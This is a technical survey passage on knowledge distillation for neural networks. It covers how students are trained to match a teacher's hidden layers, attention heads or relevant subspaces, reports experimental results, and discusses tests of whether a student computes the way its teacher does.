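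*MTA* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) matches distances instead. It computes the cosine distance between every two words in the lower layers, and between every two noun or verb phrases in the higher ones, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's distances. All these relational losses are unchanged if every vector in the student's layer is rotated in the same way, because rotation doesn't affect the distances or similarities. This is useful because there is no reason to expect two networks to use the same coordinates. But it also means that a perfect score doesn't show that one network's later layers could use the other's activations.

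### Which layers to pair

A student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so some teacher layers have no counterpart. Researchers usually pair the student's layers with evenly spaced teacher layers. *ALP-KD* (2020) argued that this discards the skipped layers for no good reason, and instead matched each student layer to a weighted combination of all the teacher's layers.

The choice of which layers to pair seems to matter much less than this suggests. In *Revisiting Intermediate-Layer Matching in Knowledge Distillation*, Yu, Wen and Mou (2025) trained three-layer students from twelve-layer teachers and deliberately included pairings that make no sense. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the students also learned from the teacher's outputs.

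| Pairing | Random starting weights | Weights copied from teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| In order, evenly spaced | 72.5 | 79.7 |
| In reverse order | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| In random order | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| All to the teacher's middle layer | 74.0 | 79.4 |

Matching the student's first layer to a late teacher layer, and its last layer to an early one, worked nearly as well as matching them in order. Yu, Wen and Mou's explanation is that, from far enough away, all the teacher's layers lie in roughly the same direction. They measured the angle between the directions from a student layer's activations to those of two different teacher layers. It was usually less than 90°, so a small step toward either teacher layer also brings the student closer to the other.

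One exception is DART, a task of turning data into sentences, where every pairing made students with random starting weights worse. Their score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, fell from 38.8 without matching to about 33 with it. Yu, Wen and Mou suspected overfitting. Another exception is *CompoDistill* (2025), which distills models that handle both images and text. It found that matching layers in groups worked better than either of two other pairing rules.

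An engineer who only wants a more accurate student can therefore pair the layers evenly and work on something else. But the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that the student works as the teacher does. Reverse matching produced almost the same accuracy, even though a student can't reproduce the teacher's steps in reverse order, so the gain must come from something other than copying those steps.

### Schedule, scale and storage

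FitNets finishes matching before distillation starts. Later methods mostly do both at once, by minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{hidden}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the hidden-layer loss. The two schedules have different effects. In the two-stage version the matching only determines where distillation begins, and nothing afterwards keeps the student's hidden layers close to the teacher's. It is also cheap, because the first stage doesn't run the student's later layers or compute its predictions. For a student with 123 million parameters, Guigon and colleagues calculated that a token in the first stage takes 44% as much computation as one in ordinary training. The joint version keeps the constraint throughout, so it is the better choice if resemblance to the teacher is itself the goal. But a small student may then have to give up some accuracy in its outputs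 to satisfy it.

The size of the activations can also cause trouble. A transformer's residual stream tends to grow with depth, so a student with fewer layers may never reach the teacher's scale. Guigon and colleagues measured the mean squared activation in the middle of their Gemma 3 teacher at about 300,000, compared with 100,000 in a smaller Gemma 3 model. They therefore divided each vector by its length before comparing them. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is

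$$\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert} \right\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a, b)$$

so the student then learns only the direction of the teacher's vector. Its length is left free, even though the length affects how much later additions to the stream can change it.

Storage often limits how many of the teacher's layers a student can be trained to match. An engineer can keep only the largest 128 probabilities at each position, but has no similar shortcut for hidden states. Guigon and colleagues stored only the middle layer of their teacher, whose hidden states have 2,560 dimensions. At two bytes per number, one layer takes up 5,120 bytes per token, ten times as much as 128 probabilities with their token numbers. For 100 billion tokens, that comes to about 51 terabytes for the probabilities, 512 terabytes for one hidden layer and 17 petabytes for all 34 layers.

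Running the teacher alongside the student avoids storing the teacher's hidden states, but repeats the teacher's computation for every student. For smaller datasets, recording the hidden states once is more practical. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that copies them out while the model runs. Capturing one hidden state per layer slowed the model by 1–3% in batch processing, while other tools slowed it by at least 20%.

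### Comparing layers as predictions

Squared error treats all directions in a layer as equally important. But two errors of the same length can have very different effects, depending on whether they fall in a direction that changes the model's predictions. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, therefore convert hidden states into probabilities before comparing them. They use the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It multiplies a hidden state by the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if the remaining layers did not exist, and applies the softmax:

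$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(l)}\big)$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary at layer $l$. If the two models share a vocabulary, their distributions have the same size whatever their widths, and no regressor is needed. Dhakal and colleagues compare them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

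$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\Vert\, m)$$

Unlike forward KL, this divergence penalizes the student both for giving a token too little probability and for giving it too much. If the teacher gives a token probability $p$ and the student gives it $q$, the penalty is about $0.35\,p$ when $q$ is almost zero and about $0.35\,q$ when $q$ is far larger than $p$.

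In the main DistillLens experiment, the researchers distilled GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, into GPT-2 small, which has 12. They matched layers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the student to layers 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 of the teacher, and also trained the student on the final outputs with reverse KL. They scored the student's answers to instructions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers. The average score over five sets of instructions was 17.6 with reverse KL alone, 20.4 with ordinary squared-error matching and 21.1 with DistillLens. For a student with 340 million parameters, the scores were 21.0, 21.3 and 23.7 respectively. The logit lens therefore improved little on squared error for the smaller student but accounted for most of the gain for the larger one.

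The number of matched layers had little effect. Matching a single middle layer raised the smaller student's score by 3.1 points, matching two, three or four layers raised it by 2.4 to 2.6, and matching five raised it by 3.6. The position of the layers also mattered little. Matching the first five, the last five or five evenly spaced layers all beat no matching, and even spacing did slightly better than the other two. Each extra layer requires another distribution over the whole vocabulary, and with six layers the graphics cards ran out of memory at the original batch size.

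Other researchers' results suggest some caution in comparing these methods. Dhakal and colleagues also tested Feature Dynamics Distillation, a 2025 method that uses the same projection with forward KL and also matches how the projected predictions change from layer to layer. Pham and colleagues tested it with the same teacher and student sizes and the same training dataset. On the four instruction sets that both groups used, it averaged 16.9 in Dhakal and colleagues' experiments and 19.5 in Pham and colleagues'. DistillLens averaged 19.4 on those four. The two groups' results for Feature Dynamics Distillation therefore differed by as much as DistillLens's advantage over it in Dhakal and colleagues' experiments.

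Describing a logit lens distribution as part of the model's "thought process", as Dhakal and colleagues do, also risks overinterpreting it, because the teacher's middle layers were trained to supply later layers, not to be read by the unembedding. Matching these distributions makes the student's activations similar to the teacher's in the directions that affect the logits most, but gives much less weight to information that the teacher stores in other directions for later layers.

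### The test at matched compute

Most of the evidence for hidden-layer matching comes from students trained briefly on one task. Guigon and colleagues tested it in pretraining, where a language model learns from general text. Their teacher had 3.4 billion parameters. Their students had 123 million and 735 million parameters and started from random weights. The smaller student was trained on up to 108 billion tokens and the larger on up to 168 billion. The researchers compared ordinary training, distillation from the teacher's top 128 probabilities, and distillation with hidden-layer matching in both the joint and the two-stage form. Every method used the same total computation, so the two-stage version, which used between 1% and 5% of it on the first stage, had less left for distillation.

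The table shows the best result for each method over a grid of settings. Loss is the cross-entropy on held-out text, and error is the percentage of wrong answers on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

| Method | Loss, 123M | Loss, 735M | Error, 123M | Error, 735M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 3.063 | 2.639 | 64.4 | 44.0 |
| Outputs only | 3.005 | 2.609 | 62.2 | 42.8 |
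| Outputs and hidden layer, joint | 3.005 | 2.608 | 63.0 | 43.0 |
| Hidden layer first, then outputs | 3.000 | 2.607 | 62.6 | 42.6 |

Joint matching made no difference to the loss. Two-stage matching lowered it by 0.005 and 0.002, which reduces perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 0.5% and 0.2%. This is less than a tenth of the improvement already gained from the teacher's outputs. Guigon and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with different seeds, but the two-stage version had the lower loss at every setting they tried, so the effect is probably real. On HellaSwag and five other tests, no method was consistently best.

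The improvement in loss was largest at settings where ordinary distillation did badly, and almost disappeared where it did well. Guigon and colleagues suggest that the first stage gives distillation a better starting point without changing what the student can eventually learn. The dependence on how well ordinary distillation did would also explain why earlier studies found larger gains. Researchers who introduce a matching method seldom tune ordinary distillation as carefully as their own method, and many compare the two by tokens instead of computation.

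### Why students cut from Qwen3-8B gained more

Yu, Xiong and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they used their recording tool for distillation. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, which they fine-tuned on half of HellaSwag. It answered 77.0% of the other half correctly. They made students by copying 9, 18 or 24 of its layers and trained them on the same half as the teacher.

| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
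|---|---|---|---|
| None after copying | 26.0 | 26.5 | 41.8 |
| Labels only | 29.5 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Teacher's outputs | 33.8 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| Outputs and hidden states | 36.2 | 55.1 | 64.8 |

Matching hidden states added between 2.0 and 3.0 percentage points at every size. These are single scores on one task, but they all point the same way. The students differed from Guigon and colleagues' in three obvious respects. They started with the teacher's weights, they had the teacher's width and so needed no regressor, and they matched several layers instead of one. Other experiments varied some of these conditions:

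| Experiment | Starting weights | Widths | Student layers matched | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guigon and colleagues | Random | Different | 1 | None consistent |
| Yu, Xiong and colleagues | Copied from teacher | Same | Several | 2–3 points |
| Yu, Wen and Mou, MNLI | Copied from teacher | Same | 3 | About 2 points |
| Yu, Wen and Mou, MNLI | Random | Same | 3 | 6–11 points |
| Dhakal and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Student's own pretraining | Different | 1–6 | 2–4 ROUGE-L points |

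Copying the teacher's weights may make matching safer, but matching can also help students that start with random weights. Copying gives the student layers that already use the teacher's coordinates, so they can make use of activations that resemble the teacher's. *Boomerang Distillation Enables Zero-Shot Model Size Interpolation* (2025) shows how much copying can affect this resemblance. When a student cut from Llama 3.2 3B kept the teacher's first two layers, all its layers were similar to the teacher's after distillation. But on MNLI, matching helped students with random weights far more than those with copied ones. On a translation task, it raised BLEU from 8 to about 17 for students with random weights and barely changed it for those with copied weights. DART is the only one of these tasks where matching hurt students with random weights and helped those with copied ones.

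Equal width isn't necessary either. Dhakal and colleagues' students were narrower than their teacher, and the smaller one gained nearly 3 points even from squared-error matching with a learned conversion. The number of matched layers is also an unlikely explanation, since matching one layer gave GPT-2 small most of its gain, and matching every student layer to a single teacher layer worked well on MNLI. But none of these experiments involved pretraining, so matching several layers might still help in pretraining.

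The amount of training fits the results better. The Qwen3 students trained on only half of one benchmark, and even the 24-layer student ended 12 points below its teacher. Guigon and colleagues' students saw more than 100 billion tokens. In the experiments on MNLI and translation, as in pretraining, matching helped most where the student did worst without it. Similarly, soft targets help most when data is scarce. Hidden states probably supply guidance that a student could also get from the teacher's outputs, given enough examples and good settings. Training the Qwen3 students for much longer would test this directly by showing whether the gap closes.

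Some engineers who make students by pruning larger models already train them without matching hidden states. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) describes a compressed Polish model that recovered from pruning by learning only from its teacher's outputs. It follows earlier work on the Minitron method, which found that outputs are enough when the student loses only a moderate number of layers. Outputs alone are the sensible default for a student with plenty of training text. With little data, matching one middle layer is worth trying, as long as it is compared with well-tuned output distillation that uses the same compute.

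The form of the target may also matter. Shi and colleagues add converted teacher activations to the student's own hidden states, rather than having the student match them directly. They freeze the student and train only the converter until the student's predictions come close to the teacher's. They then remove the teacher and the converter and train the student to reproduce the improved hidden states on its own, using text it generates. These targets have the student's width and coordinates, and the student's later layers can already use them.

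With three pairs of teacher and student, Shi and colleagues' method scored 39.1%, 40.2% and 41.4% on AMC, a set of 40 competition problems. On-policy distillation from outputs alone scored 35.3%, 33.1% and 38.8% after the same number of student updates. A method that matched hidden states through a fixed conversion scored 33.3%, 29.7% and 38.9%, worse than outputs alone for two of the three pairs. Averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, Shi and colleagues' method solved between one and three more of the 40 problems than outputs alone, and on harder problems it sometimes had no advantage.

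## Matching only the components that do the task

A layer computes many things at once, so a student that matches a whole layer also learns to match activations that have nothing to do with the task at hand. An engineer who wants to transfer a single skill, and knows which of the teacher's attention heads carry it out, can match only those heads. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) introduced this method in *Circuit Distillation*. Their teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and their students were Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion. The method has five steps:

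1. Find the heads that carry out the task in the teacher and in the student.
2. Ablate each of these heads in turn and record how accurate the network still is.
3. Pair each student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar impact.
4. Train the student on the task, with an extra loss that rewards similar activations in paired heads.
5. Update only the weights of the student's paired heads.

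They tested it on two tasks. In entity tracking, the model reads a list such as "The lamp is in Box D, the coin is in Box K" and must complete "Box D contains the". In the theory-of-mind task, it reads a short story about two characters and must say what one of them believes, even if that character didn't see what the other did.

### The teacher's circuit

Wadhwa and colleagues chose entity tracking because its circuit was already known. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, had found it in an earlier model, Llama-7B. They used path patching, which restricts activation patching to one route to measure how much one head affects the output directly or through a particular later head. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer's logit and worked backward.

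The circuit has 72 heads in four groups. The first group, at the earlier mention of the queried box, collects information about the clause containing that mention. The second, at the box's label in the question, picks up the position of the right object in the list. The third carries that position to the last token. The fourth, the "value fetchers", uses the position to attend to the object and copy it. When Prakash and colleagues mean-ablated every other head, these 72 scored 0.66, the same as the full model, while random sets of heads scored almost zero. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place, so the circuit describes only the attention part of the computation.

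Fine-tuning a Llama model on arithmetic raises its accuracy at entity tracking, mostly by strengthening the heads it already uses for that task. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their teacher on arithmetic first. Its entity-tracking accuracy was then 0.85, or 0.81 with only the circuit's heads active. For the theory-of-mind task, they fine-tuned the teacher on instructions, ranked its heads by activation patching and kept the most important ones, without establishing what each one does.

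### Pairing heads by ablation impact

Let $A_S$ be the intact student's accuracy, $A_S(h)$ its accuracy without head $h$, and $A_T(g)$ the teacher's accuracy without head $g$. Wadhwa and colleagues define the two heads' impacts as

$$\Delta_S(h) = A_S - A_S(h) \qquad\qquad \Delta_T(g) = A_S - A_T(g)$$

and pair $h$ with the $g$ that makes the difference between them smallest. Both impacts start from the student's accuracy, which is meant to put the teacher's heads on the student's scale. But the student's accuracy then cancels out:

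$$\lvert \Delta_S(h) - \Delta_T(g) \rvert = \lvert A_T(g) - A_S(h) \rvert$$

The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two networks equally accurate, even if one network has lost far more than the other. Suppose the intact student scores 0.72 and the intact teacher 0.85, and ablating single heads gives these invented results:

| Ablated head | Accuracy left | Impact, from student's baseline | Impact, from own baseline |
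|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Student 2 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Teacher 3 | 0.83 | −0.11 | 0.02 |

The rule pairs student head 1 with teacher head 1, and student head 2 with teacher head 2. Student head 2, which hardly matters, therefore learns from a head that is worth 12 points to the teacher. If the rule measured each network's losses from that network's own baseline, it would pair student head 1 with teacher head 2, and student head 2 with teacher head 3.

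The rule can also fail when removing any single head has little effect, which is common because backup heads often compensate. If no single ablation brought this teacher below 0.72, the rule would match every student head whose removal hurts performance to the teacher's most important head.

Two heads can have the same impact and do different jobs, and a different baseline wouldn't solve this more basic problem. Removing a value fetcher and removing a head that carries the object's position might each lower the score by five points. If the rule pairs a value fetcher in the teacher with a position head in the student, it trains the student head to represent the object itself when it should pass on the position. *KDFP* (2026), a distillation method for language models, leaves attention heads out because the heads of a pretrained student have already specialized in their own way, which makes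 a meaningful match hard to guarantee. The rule would also find a partner for a teacher head that has no real counterpart in the student. Such heads may exist, since *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT2 has a close counterpart to one of GPT-2's heads for comparing numbers but not to its heads for copying names.

### Comparing two heads with CKA

Wadhwa and colleagues compare paired heads with CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It measures whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in the same way. First subtract each set's average. Then let $K_{ij}$ be the inner product of the student's activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ the same for the teacher's. In its linear form,

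$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2 \; \sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

which is the cosine between the two tables of similarities.

For example, a student head might output 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four prompts, while a teacher head outputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The teacher's first number matches the student's output, and its second distinguishes prompts for which the student's output is the same. The first row of $K$ is 1, 1, −1, −1 and the first row of $L$ is 2, 0, 0, −2. Over all four rows, the products of matching entries add up to 16, and the squared entries add up to 16 for $K$ and 32 for $L$, so CKA is $16/\sqrt{16 \times 32}$, or 0.71. If the teacher's second number were half as large, CKA would be 0.97, although the student's output still wouldn't distinguish those prompts. CKA can therefore be high even when the student lacks a weak signal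 that later layers need.

Like the relational losses for whole layers, CKA doesn't change if all of one head's activations are rotated together. It also doesn't change if they are all multiplied by the same number. Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make it invariant to every invertible linear transformation, because such a score would be the same for every pair of layers with at least as many neurons as there are input examples.

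Other researchers have warned against relying on the score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2023) easily altered CKA values with little change in what the networks did. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, whereas the result of model stitching does, because it measures how well a network works when one network's early layers are connected to another's later ones.

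### The loss and the weights it updates

The complete loss for circuit distillation is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{c} \big(1 - \text{CKA}_c\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the cross-entropy against the teacher's answers, the sum runs over the pairs of heads, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Wadhwa and colleagues compute CKA over a batch of prompts, using each head's output at the last token before the output matrix. The CKA term therefore affects what information a head gathers but not how the head writes it to the residual stream, which the student has to learn from the task loss. For heads that work at earlier tokens, as two of the four groups in Llama-7B's circuit do, comparing outputs at the last token would miss the relevant activity.

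Training changes only the query, key, value and output weights of the paired heads, which make up 11–15% of the student's heads. Several heads in a Llama 3 model share key and value weights, so some heads outside the circuit change slightly too.

### Results on two tasks

The table shows each student's accuracy with all its components active. The last four methods all update only the circuit's heads.

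| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Soft targets ($T = 2$), all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and whole-layer CKA | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and CKA, random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
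| Answers and CKA, pairs by impact | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

On entity tracking, the 3B student closed 10 points of its 13-point gap with the teacher, compared with 6 when trained with soft targets. With only its circuit's heads active, it scored 0.79, close to the teacher's 0.81. The gains were smaller on theory of mind, where the 3B student stayed 11 points behind the teacher's 0.76. Using CKA without the task loss did not help. The 3B student stayed at 0.73 on entity tracking and fell to 0.55 on theory of mind.

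Random pairing made every student worse than it was before training, so a bad match is harmful. Comparing circuit distillation with whole-layer matching is a better test of whether engineers need to pair heads at all, and circuit distillation wins by only 2 to 5 points. For the 3B student on theory of mind, the difference isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.19$). The significance tests compare two trained students' answers to the same questions, so they don't account for how much the results would vary if the students were trained again.

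The students could also have reached similar accuracy on entity tracking without a teacher. When Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned the students directly on the arithmetic data that had improved the teacher, the 3B model scored 0.83 and the 1B model scored 0.77. But circuit distillation concentrated the skill more in the known heads. With only those heads active, the 3B model scored 0.79 after circuit distillation and 0.75 after fine-tuning on arithmetic. This concentration is useful to someone who wants to study or monitor the skill, but less so to someone who only wants accurate answers.

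### Whether the heads took on the teacher's roles

To check whether the student now solves the task as the teacher does, Wadhwa and colleagues tested the 1B entity-tracking student on new prompts:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CKA of 34 paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
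| Rank correlation of causal scores | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the weakest evidence, since the loss trains the student to raise it. But the similarity does extend to new prompts. The same student heads' CKA with other heads in the teacher's circuit stayed between 0.30 and 0.35, so the rise is also specific to the pairs.

The attention test is more informative. The teacher's value fetchers attend from the last token to the object in the queried box, and the student's partner heads learned to attend there more strongly, even though the loss never compares attention patterns. This result covers only three pairs of heads, selected because both heads in each pair were already among the most important value fetchers in their networks.

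The causal scores come from repeating the first stage of path patching, which measures how much the answer's probability changes when a head's direct contribution to the output is corrupted. After circuit distillation, the most important student heads were more often the partners of the most important teacher heads. This is the best evidence that the heads took on similar roles, because the CKA term doesn't measure a head's effect on the answer. But with a correlation of 0.55, many pairs still have quite different ranks. The test also covers only the last step of the circuit, so it can't show whether the student finds the object's position the way the teacher does.

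Before training, paired heads were hardly more alike (0.37) than unpaired ones, and their causal scores were only weakly correlated, although the pairing rule is supposed to match heads by importance. The rule seems to have mostly assigned roles that the student's heads then learned, instead of finding heads that already had those roles. If so, it is unclear why random pairing did so much damage. Repeating the experiment with other pairing rules, such as matching heads by attention pattern or by initial CKA, would help explain this.

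### When the method is usable

Circuit distillation requires access to both networks' weights and knowledge of the teacher's circuit for the skill. The student must already have a weak version of the skill, because an engineer can't learn what a head does by ablating it in a student that can't do the task. Wadhwa and colleagues recommend ordinary distillation for making a small, generally capable model, since the circuit for a broad ability might include most of the network. An engineer could then use circuit distillation to strengthen one skill in that model.

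### Supervising heads without pairing them

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, avoids the pairing problem by comparing groups of heads. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary and chooses diagnosis codes from a long list. It writes each code one character at a time, so the choice between two similar codes depends on a single token. Saha Roy ranked the teacher's 1,600 heads by their causal effect on such choices, took a weighted average of the top 40 heads' attention, and trained the student's own top 40 heads to have a similar average at the same tokens. The student also learned from the teacher's written reasoning.

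To measure the effect, Saha Roy found each trained student's 40 most important heads and patched their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. In SmolLM3-3B, a student from a different model family, these heads restored 42% of the original choice between similar codes before training, 48% after training on the teacher's text alone, and 77% with the attention loss added. The student's accuracy at coding didn't detectably improve.

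The control experiments suggest that the position of the loss in the text and the choice of teacher heads both matter. Applying the loss at random tokens reduced the restored share to 30%. With unselected teacher heads as the target, the share stayed between 41% and 46%. Training 40 random student heads raised the share to 59%. More surprisingly, training the 40 student heads that most opposed the right choice raised it to about 84%, at least as much as training the top 40. At most one of these opposing heads was among the student's most important heads afterward. A loss on particular heads can therefore change which heads carry out a task, so researchers have to find the student's circuit again after training.

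### Matching only the relevant directions

A layer can also be divided into directions, each of which is a weighted combination of its neurons. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) use this for image classifiers in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*. Their method, SubDistill, is for students that need only a few of the teacher's classes, such as different kinds of truck. At each matched layer it minimizes the average of

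$$\big\lVert V(a_S - \mu_S) - U^\top (a_T - \mu_T) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_T$ are the student's and teacher's activations, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_T$ are their averages. Each column of $U$ is one of the teacher's relevant directions, and $U$ has as many columns as the student's layer has dimensions. $V$ is a learned matrix that can rotate or reflect the student's activations but not stretch them. Unlike the regressor in FitNets, $V$ can't amplify a weak signal, so the student has to learn the signal at its proper strength. Chormai and colleagues prove that if this loss reaches zero, the CKA between the student's activations and the teacher's selected directions is exactly 1.

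To choose $U$, SubDistill computes the teacher's margin on each image, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's top two probabilities. The gradient of the margin shows which directions in the layer affect the decision. SubDistill favors directions in which the activations both vary and influence the margin.

A small network designed for phones, trained with a large convolutional teacher, reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet's truck classes when it learned only from the teacher's outputs, 78.4% with the best of three other layer-matching methods, and 89.1% with SubDistill. The teacher reached 93.6%. SubDistill's advantage was larger with less data. On wading birds, with a quarter of the training images, the students scored 77.1%, 80.8% and 91.2%, in the same order.

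Most of this gain remains without the relevant directions. When Chormai and colleagues used random directions, the truck student still reached 86.3%. With the directions in which the teacher's activations vary most, regardless of their effect on the margin, it reached 88.9%. Subtracting the student's average mattered more, because a large average makes the loss much steeper in one direction than in the others and so harder to minimize. On CIFAR-100's classes of people, the full SubDistill method scored 60.9%. It scored 57.7% with random directions and 47.7% without the subtraction, about the same as learning from outputs alone (47.5%).

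Chormai and colleagues also compared heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision. The heatmaps of SubDistill's students were closer to the teacher's than other students' were, for example in showing reliance on a bird's head and beak. This is evidence that SubDistill's students and the teacher use similar parts of the image, but they could still combine that information differently.

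### Skills that don't separate cleanly

These methods work best when a skill occupies a part of the teacher that researchers can isolate. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found that skills are often harder to separate. They trained small networks on two unrelated families of puzzles about strings of bits, then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family, stopping only when removing more would have damaged that skill. A little retraining still often brought back part of the second skill. Some neurons were important to both skills, and the amount of overlap depended heavily on the random seed. Extra training on the first family, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights toward zero together, separated the skills well enough to remove the second one permanently.

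Michaud and colleagues also compared distillation with pruning, which deletes parts of a trained network and then retrains the rest. To recognize even digits with 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed fewer neurons or fewer training examples than distilled ones. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to predict Python code and compared it with students distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The pruned networks did much better for a given size and amount of training data. But the distilled students started from random weights, while the pruned networks kept weights from a long pretraining, so the result supports starting from a trained network more than it supports pruning itself. Engineers can also combine the two methods by distilling into a pruned network.

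Pruning the components with the lowest estimated importance worked better at first than pruning random ones, but after enough retraining the two kinds of network performed about equally well. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the skill of predicting Python isn't confined to particular neurons. Poor estimates of importance may partly explain the result. The estimates correlated well with the measured effect of ablation for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale), but hardly at all for dimensions of the residual stream (0.05).

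Another of their experiments suggests why a specialized student may need broad training first. The task was to tell whether the number of 1s among 16 particular bits is odd or even. When the training data also included the same problem for each of four groups of 4 bits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task. No network learned it from data containing only the full task, even after 2 billion examples. The task is artificial, and Michaud and colleagues point out that many real skills can be learned from narrow data alone.

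## Checking whether a student computes as its teacher does

A student can agree with its teacher on nearly every ordinary input and still reach its answers differently. Researchers look for such differences in four main ways. They alter the inputs to see which cues each network relies on, compare the two networks' activations, locate the components that carry out a task in each network, and intervene on those components to measure their effects. Many students start with some of the teacher's weights, so none of these checks can show by itself that distillation made the two networks alike.

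### Altered inputs

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, tested which cues a student relies on. They describe each input by a list of attributes $z$, such as an object's shape and its background, which a process $g$ turns into an image. A network $f$ uses the set of attributes $I$ as its mechanism if changing all the other attributes leaves its output the same:

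$$f(g(z')) = f(g(z)) \quad \text{for every } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I$$

If most photographs of cows show grass, a network could recognize cows by their shape or by the grass. Testing it on a photograph of a cow on a beach can show which it uses, unlike testing it on ordinary photographs, where the two usually appear together.

In their first experiments, Wu and colleagues used images with up to three cues to the class: a CIFAR-10 photograph, a small picture of clothing whose class had the same number, and a box of random pixels that covered part of the photograph and whose position depended on the class. They made seven datasets, one for each combination of one or more cues. They trained teachers on each dataset, distilled every teacher on each, and tested every student on each, which gave 343 results for each distillation method. The students had the same architecture as the teachers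 and learned from the teachers' outputs without labels.

When both the teacher's training data and the transfer set contained the box, the student learned to use the box with nearly 100% accuracy and ignored the photograph. This student was faithful, since the teacher relied on the same shortcut. But a student could also learn a cue its teacher had never used. If a teacher that used only the box labeled images that also contained clothing, its labels matched both cues, so the student could learn to use the clothing.

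A second experiment shows how a good teacher can produce a student that relies on a shortcut. The inputs were strings of bits. The correct answer was whether a particular group of bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and other bits in the string determined which group to use. The teacher learned this rule. In some or all strings in the transfer set, two extra bits gave the same answer by a much simpler rule. The students learned the hard rule as long as some strings lacked this shortcut, although they took longer when such strings were rarer. When the extra bits always gave the answer, the students never learned the hard rule. Both rules then fit the teacher's outputs perfectly, so training the students to match those outputs did not favor the harder one.

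Wu and colleagues tried two other losses. Jacobian matching penalizes differences in how the two networks' probabilities respond to small changes in the input. It made students somewhat less likely to learn cues that only the transfer set contained, and in the bit task it helped them learn the hard rule sooner. Contrastive distillation trains the student's last hidden layer so that a small extra network can detect whether a student activation and a teacher activation came from the same input. It produced the students whose outputs were closest to their teachers' and made them much less likely to use the box unless both datasets contained it. However, these students learned slowly and lost around 40% in accuracy when trained for the same number of passes. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other datasets.

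An engineer can apply the same check to real inputs by changing one attribute at a time and comparing the two networks' answers. The check covers only the attributes the engineer thinks to change, and it can't distinguish two procedures that use the same attributes. A network that sorts a list and one that counts its duplicates both depend on every number in the list, so they would pass as having the same mechanism.

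### Similar activations

Researchers can look inside the networks by comparing activations, but the result depends heavily on which layers they compare. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Nabeelah Faumi and Deshan Sumanathilaka compared the 12-layer GPT-2 small with the 6-layer DistilGPT2 on 1,000 short stories. They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a story, then computed CKA twice, once between layers with the same number and once between layers at the same relative depth, which pairs the student's last layer with the teacher's last.

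| Part of the student | CKA, same layer number | CKA, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

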